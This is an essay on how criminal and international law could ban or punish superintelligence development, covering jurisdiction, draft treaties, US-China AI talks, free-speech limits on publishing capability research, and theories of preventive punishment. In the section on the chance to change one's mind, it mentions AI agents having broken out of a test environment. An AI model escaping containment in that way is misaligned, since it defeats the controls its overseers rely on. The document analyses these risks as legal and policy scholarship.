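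Building a superintelligence is not a crime under either the Genocide Convention or the Rome Statute. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a laboratory director who merely accepts a risk to everyone lacks that intent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggests extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to develop superintelligence. The draft is published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its suggestion would require amending the Rome Statute, which currently defines crimes against humanity as part of an attack on a civilian population. The United States and China, where most of the leading laboratories are based, have not joined the International Criminal Court.

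### When a state may prosecute conduct abroad

International law recognises several grounds on which a state can apply its criminal law:

- Territory covers crimes committed wholly or partly within the state.
- Nationality covers a state's own citizens and companies, wherever they act.
- Effects covers conduct abroad that causes harm inside the state.
- Protection of the state covers foreign conduct aimed at its security or basic functions, such as spying or forging its currency.
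- Universal jurisdiction covers a few crimes, such as piracy, that any state may punish.

The effects ground comes largely from the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship, and eight Turks died. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute the French officer who had been on watch, because the deaths occurred on the Turkish ship. States later adopted a different rule for collisions, but they still rely on the effects ground in other cases.

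Jurisdiction based on effects is poorly suited to a ban on superintelligence. If a superintelligence harmed people everywhere, every state would have jurisdiction, but by then prosecution might be pointless. Before then, there would be no effect on which to base jurisdiction. Courts have partly solved this problem for conspiracy. In *Liangsiriprasert v Government of the United States* (1990), about a plan made in Thailand to smuggle heroin, the Privy Council held that a court can try people for agreeing abroad to commit a crime within its territory, even if they have not yet done anything there. But a plan to train a model in Malaysia is not a plan to commit a crime in England, even if people in England fear the result.

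A government might instead claim that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens its security. In *United States v. Yousef* (2003), the Second Circuit accepted a similar argument about Ramzi Yousef, who had plotted in the Philippines to blow up about a dozen American airliners. But Yousef was targeting the United States to change its foreign policy, whereas an AI laboratory is usually not targeting anyone. If a danger to the whole world were enough, every state could prosecute every laboratory. That would amount to universal jurisdiction, which the same court refused to extend even to terrorism. States that want this power should agree by treaty to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on their territory, as they have for hijacking and torture.

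American courts also presume that a federal statute covers only conduct in the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a court that finds no such indication asks whether the conduct that the statute focuses on happened in the United States. Prosecutors would cite an older exception from *United States v. Bowman* (1922), which involved a scheme to cheat a government-owned shipping company over fuel oil in Rio de Janeiro. The Supreme Court held that Congress must have meant to punish frauds on the government wherever they occurred. The exception probably would not cover an AI ban, which protects the public rather than the government's own property. Congress could settle the question by stating in one sentence that the ban applies abroad, as it did in the statute on weapons programmes run by foreign terrorist powers.

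### One run in four countries

Suppose the example laboratory spreads its stage 3 run across four countries. The researchers work in Paris and send commands to a data centre in Malaysia. An American company owns the chips, and the investors are in London. Under laws invented for this example, France, the United States and the UK ban unlicensed training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, but Malaysia does not. The run exceeds that limit.

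| Country | Link to the run | Who could face charges there | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Researchers control the run from Paris | The researchers | The best evidence is in Malaysia |
| Malaysia | The chips do the training there | Nobody | No offence |
| United States | An American company owns the chips | The company and its managers | The ban may not apply abroad |
| UK | Investors pay from London | The investors | The run happens outside the UK |

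France has the best case because its criminal code treats an offence as committed in France if any of its constituent acts took place there, and typing the command that starts the run should count. Prosecutors would still want the data centre's logs to prove how large the run was. If the researchers moved to Kuala Lumpur, France would also need Malaysia to extradite them, and extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

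The chip owner's nationality gives the United States jurisdiction over the run, though ownership of the chips does not by itself. International law would therefore let Congress punish the company for renting out chips that it knew the laboratory would use illegally. If Congress had not said that the ban applied abroad, the outcome might depend on the wording of the offence. A ban on "supplying" computing power might cover a contract that managers signed in California, while a ban on "carrying out" a training run would probably not.

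American prosecutors would find it harder to charge the researchers in Paris as the company's accomplices. Lawrence Hoskins, a British citizen who worked in France for the engineering group Alstom, was charged in the United States over bribes to Indonesian officials. In 2018 the Second Circuit held that prosecutors could not use conspiracy or complicity to convict a foreigner whom the bribery statute did not cover, because Congress had listed the kinds of people it meant to punish. If an AI ban contained a similar list, foreign researchers not on it might also escape conspiracy and complicity charges.

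Prosecutors in London could charge the investors with conspiracy if the investors had agreed to the run. Under section 1A of the Criminal Law Act 1977, an agreement to do something abroad can be a conspiracy if the act is a crime both in England and in the country where it will happen. The run is lawful in Malaysia, but the researchers' part of it is illegal in France, which is probably enough to meet this test. If the researchers also moved to Malaysia, the charge would fail unless Parliament had extended the ban to conduct abroad.

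In this example, Malaysia could stop the run more easily than any of the others but has the least legal power to do so. A treaty would help most by obliging the host country to pass a law. Until that law passed, the United States could use its control over chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the Commerce Department has added restrictions on Chinese organisations renting advanced processors in overseas data centres. President Trump has gone further and announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither measure would require proof that anyone was planning a superintelligence.

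### What the draft treaties require of national law

Scher and colleagues want national research bans, and want police and intelligence agencies to help find unregistered chips. The separate draft on the book's website gives more detail about the laws. Its Article I requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Article IX requires each state to have an agency that can penalise restricted research, and to pass any statutes needed. Penalties must be proportionate and severe enough to deter people.

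Article IV also obliges states to ban training runs above the draft's compute limits, but it doesn't mention penalties. A state could arguably comply by giving a regulator the power to switch off a data centre, without making the training a crime. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither article expressly covers a state's nationals abroad. A drafter who wanted to cover the researchers if they moved to Malaysia should add a nationality clause.

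A legislature could not safely copy the draft word for word. Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation aims to create a superintelligence. Governments can accept such a presumption in their dealings with one another, but in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume a defendant's intent. American prosecutors would need either evidence of that aim or an offence that does not require it.

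A criminal statute that copies treaty language can also cover far too much. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which closely follows the treaty's broad definition of a chemical weapon. She was sentenced to six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant to cover such a local crime. A statute against activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, a phrase in Article I of the website's draft, would expose people who pose no serious danger to similar prosecutions.

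The draft treats insiders more generously than most conspiracy laws do. Article X requires states to protect people who report actual, attempted or planned violations in good faith, including from criminal action taken in retaliation. An engineer who joined the project and then reported it might therefore avoid prosecution even if officials failed to stop the training run. States would also have to offer her asylum or humanitarian protection.

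### States that stay outside or build it themselves

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses, but they explain why both drafts would pressure countries that had not joined.

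A treaty can't oblige a non-member to pass a criminal law. Members can refuse to trade with a non-member, and under Article VI of the website's draft they would normally refuse to sell it AI chips. Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" against both members and non-members. States should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, but as a last resort they could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre.

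The draft would allow strikes on "credible evidence" that someone imminently intends to start the prohibited work. A court could not convict anyone of an attempt on that basis, because the standard of proof is lower and the work has not begun. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members can consent to strikes on their own territory, but they can't take away a non-member's protection under the Charter, so a strike on a non-member's data centre would probably be illegal without the Security Council's approval.

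If a government runs the project itself, criminal law is weaker still. Its prosecutors are unlikely to charge its own scientists, and its legislature can exempt them, as American law exempts the government's nuclear weapons programme. Resolution 1540 would be a poor model because it covers only non-state actors. Immunity also limits foreign courts. In the *Arrest Warrant* case of 2002, the International Court of Justice held that Belgium had broken international law by issuing a warrant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo's serving foreign minister. Other states would have to rely on inspections, sanctions and diplomacy, and perhaps charge private suppliers within their jurisdiction.

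### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China are discussing AI risks but have announced no agreement to ban superintelligence or punish its developers. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where Beijing wrote "AI". So an agreement on "super intelligence" may not be about superintelligence in the sense a ban would use.

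The two governments planned the next exchange for November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination so that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ.

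Bessent also said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump still opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even the incident channel would depend on national law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to it, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. Such reporting laws would be much easier to negotiate than a ban, and they would give prosecutors some of the records needed to enforce one.

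## Publishing research that makes AI more capable: criminal law and free speech

A treaty that required the United States to punish AI research would still be subject to the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Under *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a treaty can't override constitutional rights. This matters most for stage 1. Suppose the example laboratory publishes a paper, with code, on an algorithm that trains a model with a third of the usual compute. The paper mentions no crime, but people who plan to build a superintelligence can read it.

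The Sanders-Casar bill probably doesn't make it illegal to publish research that makes AI more capable. Sanders and Casar's summary refers to developing and deploying superintelligence, not to publishing research. A legislature that wanted to punish researchers for publishing would need to create a separate offence.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to check the facts. Officials replied that the article contained secret data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

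In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Milwaukee, ordered *The Progressive* not to publish the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. He relied heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk", meaning that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, the mistake could be corrected later, but wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war.

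Warren refused to lift the order in June, in another decision called *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), even though the government had mistakenly left a report containing the bomb's three key concepts on the public shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Other newspapers then published much of the information, and the government gave up. The magazine printed the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*

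Warren's reasoning would suit a prosecutor in an AI case, because an efficient training algorithm is also a shortcut rather than a complete recipe, and the feared harm is also irreversible. But his decision is weak authority. It was a preliminary order by one trial judge, no appeal court ruled on it, and nobody was convicted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the constitutional question is unresolved. American courts are more suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance than of punishment afterwards, so a criminal law might be easier to defend than Warren's order in that respect. It might be harder to defend in another, because Warren was dealing with a weapon that everyone knew would work.

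Another problem with the disparity of risk argument is that if a judge compares only the worst outcomes, any chance of extinction, however small, justifies censoring almost anything. The judge should also ask how much the publication adds to that chance. Scientists quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* suggested that many competent colleagues could work out the bomb's basic secret from public sources. If three other teams are close to finding the laboratory's algorithm, suppressing the paper may delay the algorithm's spread by only a few months.

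### What American courts let governments punish

A law that singled out papers by subject would normally have to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Preventing human extinction is a compelling interest, but prosecutors would struggle to show that suppressing a particular paper was necessary to achieve it. They would therefore prefer to argue that the paper belongs to a category of speech with less protection.

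Prosecutors would struggle to treat publishing such research as incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish advocacy only if it aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A paper on training efficiency doesn't urge anyone to do anything, and any crime it contributed to might be years away. Even an essay calling on engineers to defy the ban would usually be protected.

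Detailed instructions for a crime are easier to punish. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people in Maryland for money, closely following a manual called *Hit Man*. He used the rifle it recommended and drilled out the serial number. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the victims' families to sue the publisher. It reasoned that words can be part of a crime, as they are in most conspiracies, and that the First Amendment does not protect them merely because they are words. One case it cited involved people who distributed a computer program for recording illegal bets.

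To get a ruling on the free-speech issue, however, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help murderers. The Fourth Circuit suggested that the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability if a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone would misuse the information. Most researchers who publish AI papers are in that position at worst. Their work has obvious lawful uses too, since a more efficient algorithm also makes translation models cheaper to train. The example laboratory's researchers would be at much greater risk if they had written in emails that they were publishing the algorithm to help another laboratory break the ban.

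A ban on "encouraging" dangerous research would probably not reach any further. Helaman Hansen took money from non-citizens by falsely promising that they could become Americans through adult adoption. He was charged under a law that punishes anyone who "encourages or induces" illegal immigration. The Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2 in 2023, but read it to cover only purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts known to be illegal, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Hansen*. The digital-rights group EFF notes that this means a lawyer can safely tell non-citizens about their rights. By the same reasoning, a lecturer could safely explain how an efficient training algorithm works.

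The law treats private advice differently from publication. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving listed foreign terrorist groups training or expert advice, even training in resolving disputes peacefully. Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations* explains that the ruling concerns speech made to the groups, under their direction or in coordination with them. Congress might similarly list foreign laboratories that were trying to build a superintelligence and prohibit experts from advising them. A researcher would then commit a crime by answering a listed laboratory's questions about her algorithm, but not by publishing the algorithm for everyone. The Court expressly said it was not suggesting that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organisations.

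### Whether code is speech

The laboratory's paper comes with code, which a computer can run without anyone understanding it. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to put certain encryption programs on the internet, because foreigners could download them. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rule. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could do so.

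Under the same rules, officials let Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but required a licence for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government can still regulate code because of what it does, under a less demanding test. The Second Circuit applied such a test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

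A court could therefore treat the laboratory's paper and its code differently. A ban on releasing ready-to-run training software is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than a ban on describing the algorithm. But a competent engineer could often turn the description into working code within days, so banning only the software might achieve little.

European legislatures have more freedom to restrict publication. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on speech that are necessary and proportionate for purposes such as public safety. Germany's constitution gives scientific research stronger protection than ordinary speech, but its courts can balance research against other constitutional values, including human life.

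### The nearest existing offences

No existing law makes it a crime to publish AI research because it might lead to superintelligence. The table shows what would happen to the laboratory's paper if a legislature rewrote some related laws to cover such research.

| Law | What it forbids | Required state of mind | Maximum prison sentence | Would an AI version cover the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
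| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that someone use the information for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans to | 20 years | Not without that intent |
| 42 U.S.C. 2274(b) | Disclosing restricted nuclear data | Reason to believe it will be used to injure the US or help a foreign nation | 10 years | Possibly |
| US patent secrecy orders | Disclosing an invention covered by an order | Knowledge of the order | 2 years | Only if the laboratory had applied for a patent |
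| US export controls | Sending controlled technical data abroad, or sharing it with foreigners, without a licence | Wilfulness | 20 years | Not if anyone can read it freely |
| Section 58, UK Terrorism Act 2000 | Recording or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Knowledge of having it and of what kind of information it is | 15 years | Yes, without a reasonable excuse |

Section 842(p) is the safest model in the United States because it requires intent or knowledge. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an older law against teaching people to make explosives, but only after interpreting it to include a similar requirement. Because of this requirement, courts would convict very few researchers under an AI version of the law.

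The rule on restricted data is much broader. Under the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Officials had warned *The Progressive* before suing, and Warren found that the magazine had "reason to believe" publication would injure the United States. An AI regulator could likewise send authors a warning letter, which would make it hard for them to deny knowing the risk. But restricted data has a recognisable subject, whereas an algorithm that saves compute could come from work on weather forecasting, and its author might not realise that it was secret.

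Patent secrecy orders avoid that problem because the government tells each inventor individually. Scher and colleagues report that the government has issued hundreds of them for cryptography over the decades. The orders would rarely affect AI research, much of which appears online without a patent application.

Export controls generally exempt published information, so a person can be punished for emailing technical data privately but not for posting it on a public website. John Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year sentence in 2009 for sharing technical data from a military drone project with Chinese and Iranian students. The exemption for published information makes sense if the aim is to keep an advantage over particular countries, but not if the aim is to stop everyone from building a superintelligence, because authors can avoid liability by sharing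 their work more widely.

Section 58 is the broadest law in the table. Prosecutors don't have to prove a terrorist purpose. However, the House of Lords held in *R v G* (2009) that the information must be of a kind that calls for an explanation and gives practical help to terrorists. Academic research can be a reasonable excuse. A similar law for AI would make researchers justify routine work to a court, and it would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

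### The Dutch flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended leaving the key details out of his paper, then supported publishing a revised version. The Dutch government meanwhile told Fouchier that sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, counted as exporting controlled technology. He faced up to six years in prison if he sent it without a licence. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012, and the paper appeared that June.

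Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Centre, challenged the licence requirement. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that Fouchier had needed the licence, and that the exemption for basic scientific research did not apply because his work had a practical aim. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

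The dispute is a useful precedent for controlling publication through export law, but it doesn't show that such control is effective. Officials treated sending a paper to a journal as an export, and they could do the same to AI researchers if the algorithm were on a list of controlled technology. However, they reviewed Fouchier's manuscript after he had finished the work and presented it at a conference, and they approved it. Officials can have a few dangerous details removed from a paper on a virus, but it is harder to see what they could remove from a paper whose whole contribution is a better algorithm.

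### Banning the research as well as the paper

A ban on publication alone would leave a laboratory free to use the algorithms it develops. The MIRI draft agreement avoids this by restricting the research itself. The restrictions cover methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the compute they need, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. An international body would classify such work as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would monitor controlled research and would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

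Researchers sometimes make restricted discoveries by accident, so the draft also requires a secure system for reporting them. A criminal law should protect anyone who uses that system.

In the United States, a ban on experiments would be easier to defend than a ban on papers, because running thousands of chips is conduct rather than speech. That distinction is less helpful when a researcher works out an algorithm on a whiteboard, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far the First Amendment protects research itself. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication and funding. Refusing public grants would be a sensible start for an American government, but it would have the weakest legal case for restricting publication.

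Enforcement would also be difficult. The stage 1 experiments take a few hours on a university cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, whom governments could plausibly interview and keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a small team with a new approach might not belong to either group.

### The case for control

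The argument for restricting algorithms depends on how fast they improve. The MIRI draft relies on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, any fixed compute limit would soon become much less effective. After three years, a single H100 chip could do more than 16 can today, and no government could inspect every computer of that size.

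Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Google researchers published the design in 2017. Nobody could have withdrawn it once other laboratories had read the paper, whereas a compute limit can be tightened after a mistake.

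The threefold figure is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues' range runs from a little under twofold to about fivefold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. If this is right, home computers will become dangerous much more slowly than the average implies, although large clusters will still benefit. Both estimates cover a period before AI systems did much AI research, so the current rate could be higher.

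### The case against it

Safety researchers, like other researchers, need to publish so that other people can find their mistakes, repeat their experiments and build on the results. Regulators also need published scaling research, because without it they can't tell what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is likely to do.

Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, owes much to researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions. The technique also helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. A censor in 2017 could reasonably have approved the early papers as safety work or banned them as capability work.

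A publication offence would also mainly restrict universities and companies that share their models, because leading laboratories already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons. The laboratories closest to superintelligence could continue their work, with fewer outsiders able to check their claims. Morland made a similar argument about nuclear secrecy. Warren answered that the public could debate hydrogen bombs without knowing how to build one. That answer is less persuasive for AI, because much of the public debate is about whether particular training methods are safe.

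An offence of publishing research that makes AI more capable would be either ineffective or too broad, depending on the state of mind it required. If prosecutors had to prove that an author wanted to help someone build a superintelligence, the offence would hardly slow algorithmic progress, because few authors want that or say so. If they only had to prove that the author should have foreseen the danger, the law would threaten much of computer science, and American courts would probably strike it down. A narrower offence would be easier to justify. It would cover privately giving a listed method to someone while knowing that the person plans a prohibited training run, so the example laboratory could still publish its stage 1 paper. If a legislature considers that paper too dangerous, it would do better to restrict the experiments behind it than to prosecute its authors for describing them.

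## Philosophical objections to punishing early and remote conduct

A law that punishes an early step towards superintelligence may be constitutional but still unfair. Debates about what to make a crime often start from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, distinguish two principles that go by this name. Under the narrower one, the state has a reason to punish conduct that itself wrongfully harms or endangers others. Under the wider one, it has a reason to punish conduct whenever doing so would efficiently prevent harm, even if some offenders endanger nobody. A precursor run for a coding tool may endanger nobody, so a ban on it relies on the wider principle.

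### The case from the scale of harm

If a superintelligence could do irreversible harm, a law that applies only when a laboratory is close to success may apply too late. This argument fits a common way of deciding whether to create a crime, which Ferzan describes in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013). Lawmakers weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, and check that the ban respects rights such as privacy and free expression.

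The argument can look strong, as some invented figures show. Suppose a run like stage 3 has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a superintelligence, which would have a 1 in 10 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, so the expected number of deaths is 8 million. Suppose police would stop 90% of dangerous projects under a law that applies at stage 3, but only 40% under one that applies at stage 5. The stage 3 law would prevent 4 million more expected deaths per project. Prison sentences for a few managers look trivial by comparison, even though 99 in 100 of these projects would never have produced a superintelligence.

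But like Judge Warren's reasoning in the hydrogen-bomb case, this arithmetic would justify punishing almost anyone. Suppose a mathematics lecturer has a 1 in 10 billion chance of teaching the student whose idea leads to extinction. Her course carries 0.8 expected deaths. If a drunk driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing one person on his way home, her course counts as 80,000 times worse than his journey. Nobody can measure a chance of 1 in 10 billion, and a laboratory could claim the same chance that its model will stop a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. Punishing its managers would then carry 0.8 expected deaths too. The arithmetic would even justify imprisoning an engineer's innocent children if that deterred him.

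A legislature can still take the scale of harm into account. It can ignore probabilities that no evidence supports, and set a much lower limit on acceptable risk for extinction than for a car crash. If experts had good grounds for the 1 in 1,000 figure, it would be an excellent reason to stop the training run, but sending someone to prison for it should depend on whether that person has done something wrong.

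### Answering for other people's choices

Ferzan was reviewing *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), in which Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch argue that weighing harms is not enough when the harm is remote, meaning that it depends on what somebody does later. Applied to AI, their argument is roughly this:

1. The state should punish people only for conduct that is wrong.
2. Adults are responsible for their own choices, not for other people's.
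3. Early AI work harms nobody unless someone later chooses to use it to build a superintelligence.
4. So a person who does only the early work deserves punishment only if he has involved himself in that later choice.

For Simester and von Hirsch, people are involved in someone else's crime if they advocate it, advise on it, or supply a product whose core function is to do harm, such as a military flamethrower but not a car. Doing something that others might copy is not enough. On this test, supplying code that is useful only for building a superintelligence would count as involvement, but supplying ordinary chips would not. In borderline cases, Simester and von Hirsch would require proof that the supplier intended the criminal use.

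In *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms*, Baker gives the example of passive begging, which supposedly signals to criminals that nobody is policing an area. The begging is harmless apart from its effect on the criminals. A laboratory is in a similar position if its lawful progress frightens a rival into starting an illegal project.

Ferzan replies that these kinds of involvement may be enough to make someone responsible, but that Simester and von Hirsch haven't shown that such involvement is necessary. She quotes Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, who denies that anyone has a moral privilege to stack flax beside a railway when they know that the trains throw sparks. For Ferzan, the question is whether the person had a good enough reason to take the risk. On her view, a laboratory that published the weights of its stage 4 model, knowing that others wanted to build a superintelligence,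 could be at fault even if it hoped they would fail.

She admits that she has only moved the problem, because lawmakers must still decide which risks are unjustified. But her question is the better one for AI because it separates the stage 1 paper, which has scientific value, from the stage 4 weights, which would give everyone a tool that otherwise takes a data centre to make.

### The chance to change one's mind

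In the example project, most of the later choices belong to the directors who started it. Simester and von Hirsch object that the state treats an adult like a child if it punishes him for something harmless because he might be tempted to do harm later. Larry Alexander and Ferzan go much further and argue that a person deserves punishment only after unleashing a risk of harm to others. In their view, if the state punishes him while he can still prevent the harm simply by deciding not to cause it, it is punishing him for what it predicts he will do.

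Alexander (2011), in *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*, adds that all intentions about the future are conditional, that people waver, and that circumstances may change how blameworthy the act would be. All three points apply to directors who plan in stage 2 to build a superintelligence several years later if the tests go well. On this theory they deserve no punishment in stage 2, however clearly their emails state the plan. They probably deserve it once they set the model to work in stage 5, even if they intend to shut it down in time, just as someone who lights a fuse has already taken a risk because he might trip on his way to stamp it out.

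R. A. Duff also wants the law to leave people room to change their minds, but he would allow liability sooner. In a passage quoted by Ferzan, he argues that objects such as an intended murder weapon are dangerous in ways their owner "cannot completely control", and that a criminal purpose can't justify creating that danger. This reply is strong at stage 4, because a thief could steal the weights and OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment. It is weak at stage 2, because idle chips in a warehouse don't endanger anyone.

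Alexander and Ferzan would still let the state intervene early. Ferzan argues that someone who intends a crime and has acted on that intention has no standing to complain when others take him seriously and stop him. A court could therefore order the laboratory in stage 3 to switch off its chips without convicting anyone. If the main aim is to prevent irreversible harm, such an order would achieve more than a prison sentence.

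### Preventive justice

Stopping people without convicting them can also be unjust. Andrew Ashworth, an Oxford criminal lawyer, told Tzannetaki and Billis in *Interview with Professors* that English law has about 25 kinds of preventive order, most of which don't require a criminal court. Breaching one can lead to five years in prison. His colleague Lucia Zedner objected that people under these orders lack the protections of a criminal trial. An order to stop training would raise the same problem if a regulator could issue it without a hearing.

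According to Carvalho's (2015) review of *Preventive Justice* (2014), Ashworth and Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but worry that this duty usually overrides its duty to respect each person's rights. One result is disproportionate sentences. If a sentence should reflect what the offender did, and preparing a crime is doing less than completing it, then a very long sentence for preparation punishes the offender for something that may never happen.

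Ashworth thinks the evidence for imprisoning people to prevent future crimes is weak. His example of such imprisonment is Imprisonment for Public Protection, a sentence that kept many English offenders in prison far longer than their crimes deserved. Parliament abolished it for new cases in 2012. Zedner (2010), in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, is similarly doubtful about predicting who will offend. A court sentencing an AI developer might have to predict both what the developer would do and what their next model could do.

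Broad offences also give officials more power to choose whom to prosecute. Zedner recalled in the interview with Tzannetaki and Billis that only 2.2% of cases reported to the police in England and Wales led to a caution or conviction. If a ban covered every laboratory that uses AI in its research, a government could prosecute a company that had criticised it and ignore a friendlier one.

Carvalho answers that *Preventive Justice* takes its principles from theories of punishment and pays too little attention to why prevention seems legitimate. People want security partly so that they can live freely. That is a good reply when the feared harm is everyone's death, but it supports prevention, not long sentences. Zedner describes a compromise that some theorists accept, in which the gravity of the offence sets a maximum sentence and judges may consider prevention within that limit. Under this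 compromise, an unlicensed stage 3 run could be a crime, but a manager who only wanted a coding tool could not get 20 years for it.

### Too many crimes

In *Overcriminalization* (2008), the philosopher Douglas Husak argues that legislatures have created far too many crimes. Among other conditions, he would require a new crime to target a nontrivial harm or evil, cover only wrongful conduct, and be no broader than its purpose demands. Duff makes a related complaint in *A Criminal Law for Citizens* about "ancillary" offences, which cover conduct that might contribute to another crime or make it harder to detect. A ban on superintelligence could easily produce dozens of these, such as failing to report a chip sale or keep training logs.

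Husak also discusses a condition requiring that more than half of the people who commit such an offence cause harm or create an unjustified risk. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on training runs might fail this condition if most runs above the limit were for harmless products.

Duff and Marshall offer the best reply, which is to regulate first and consider punishment afterwards. Drivers are bad at judging how much they can safely drink, so the state sets an alcohol limit. A few people can drive safely above it and know it, but they still do wrong by ignoring a reasonable rule that protects everyone, and the state may punish them for that. Duff and Marshall also consider letting expert drivers earn an exemption by passing a test. A licence to exceed a compute limit would work in much the same way. Laboratories, like drivers, probably need a limit because they are tempted to overrate their own judgement.

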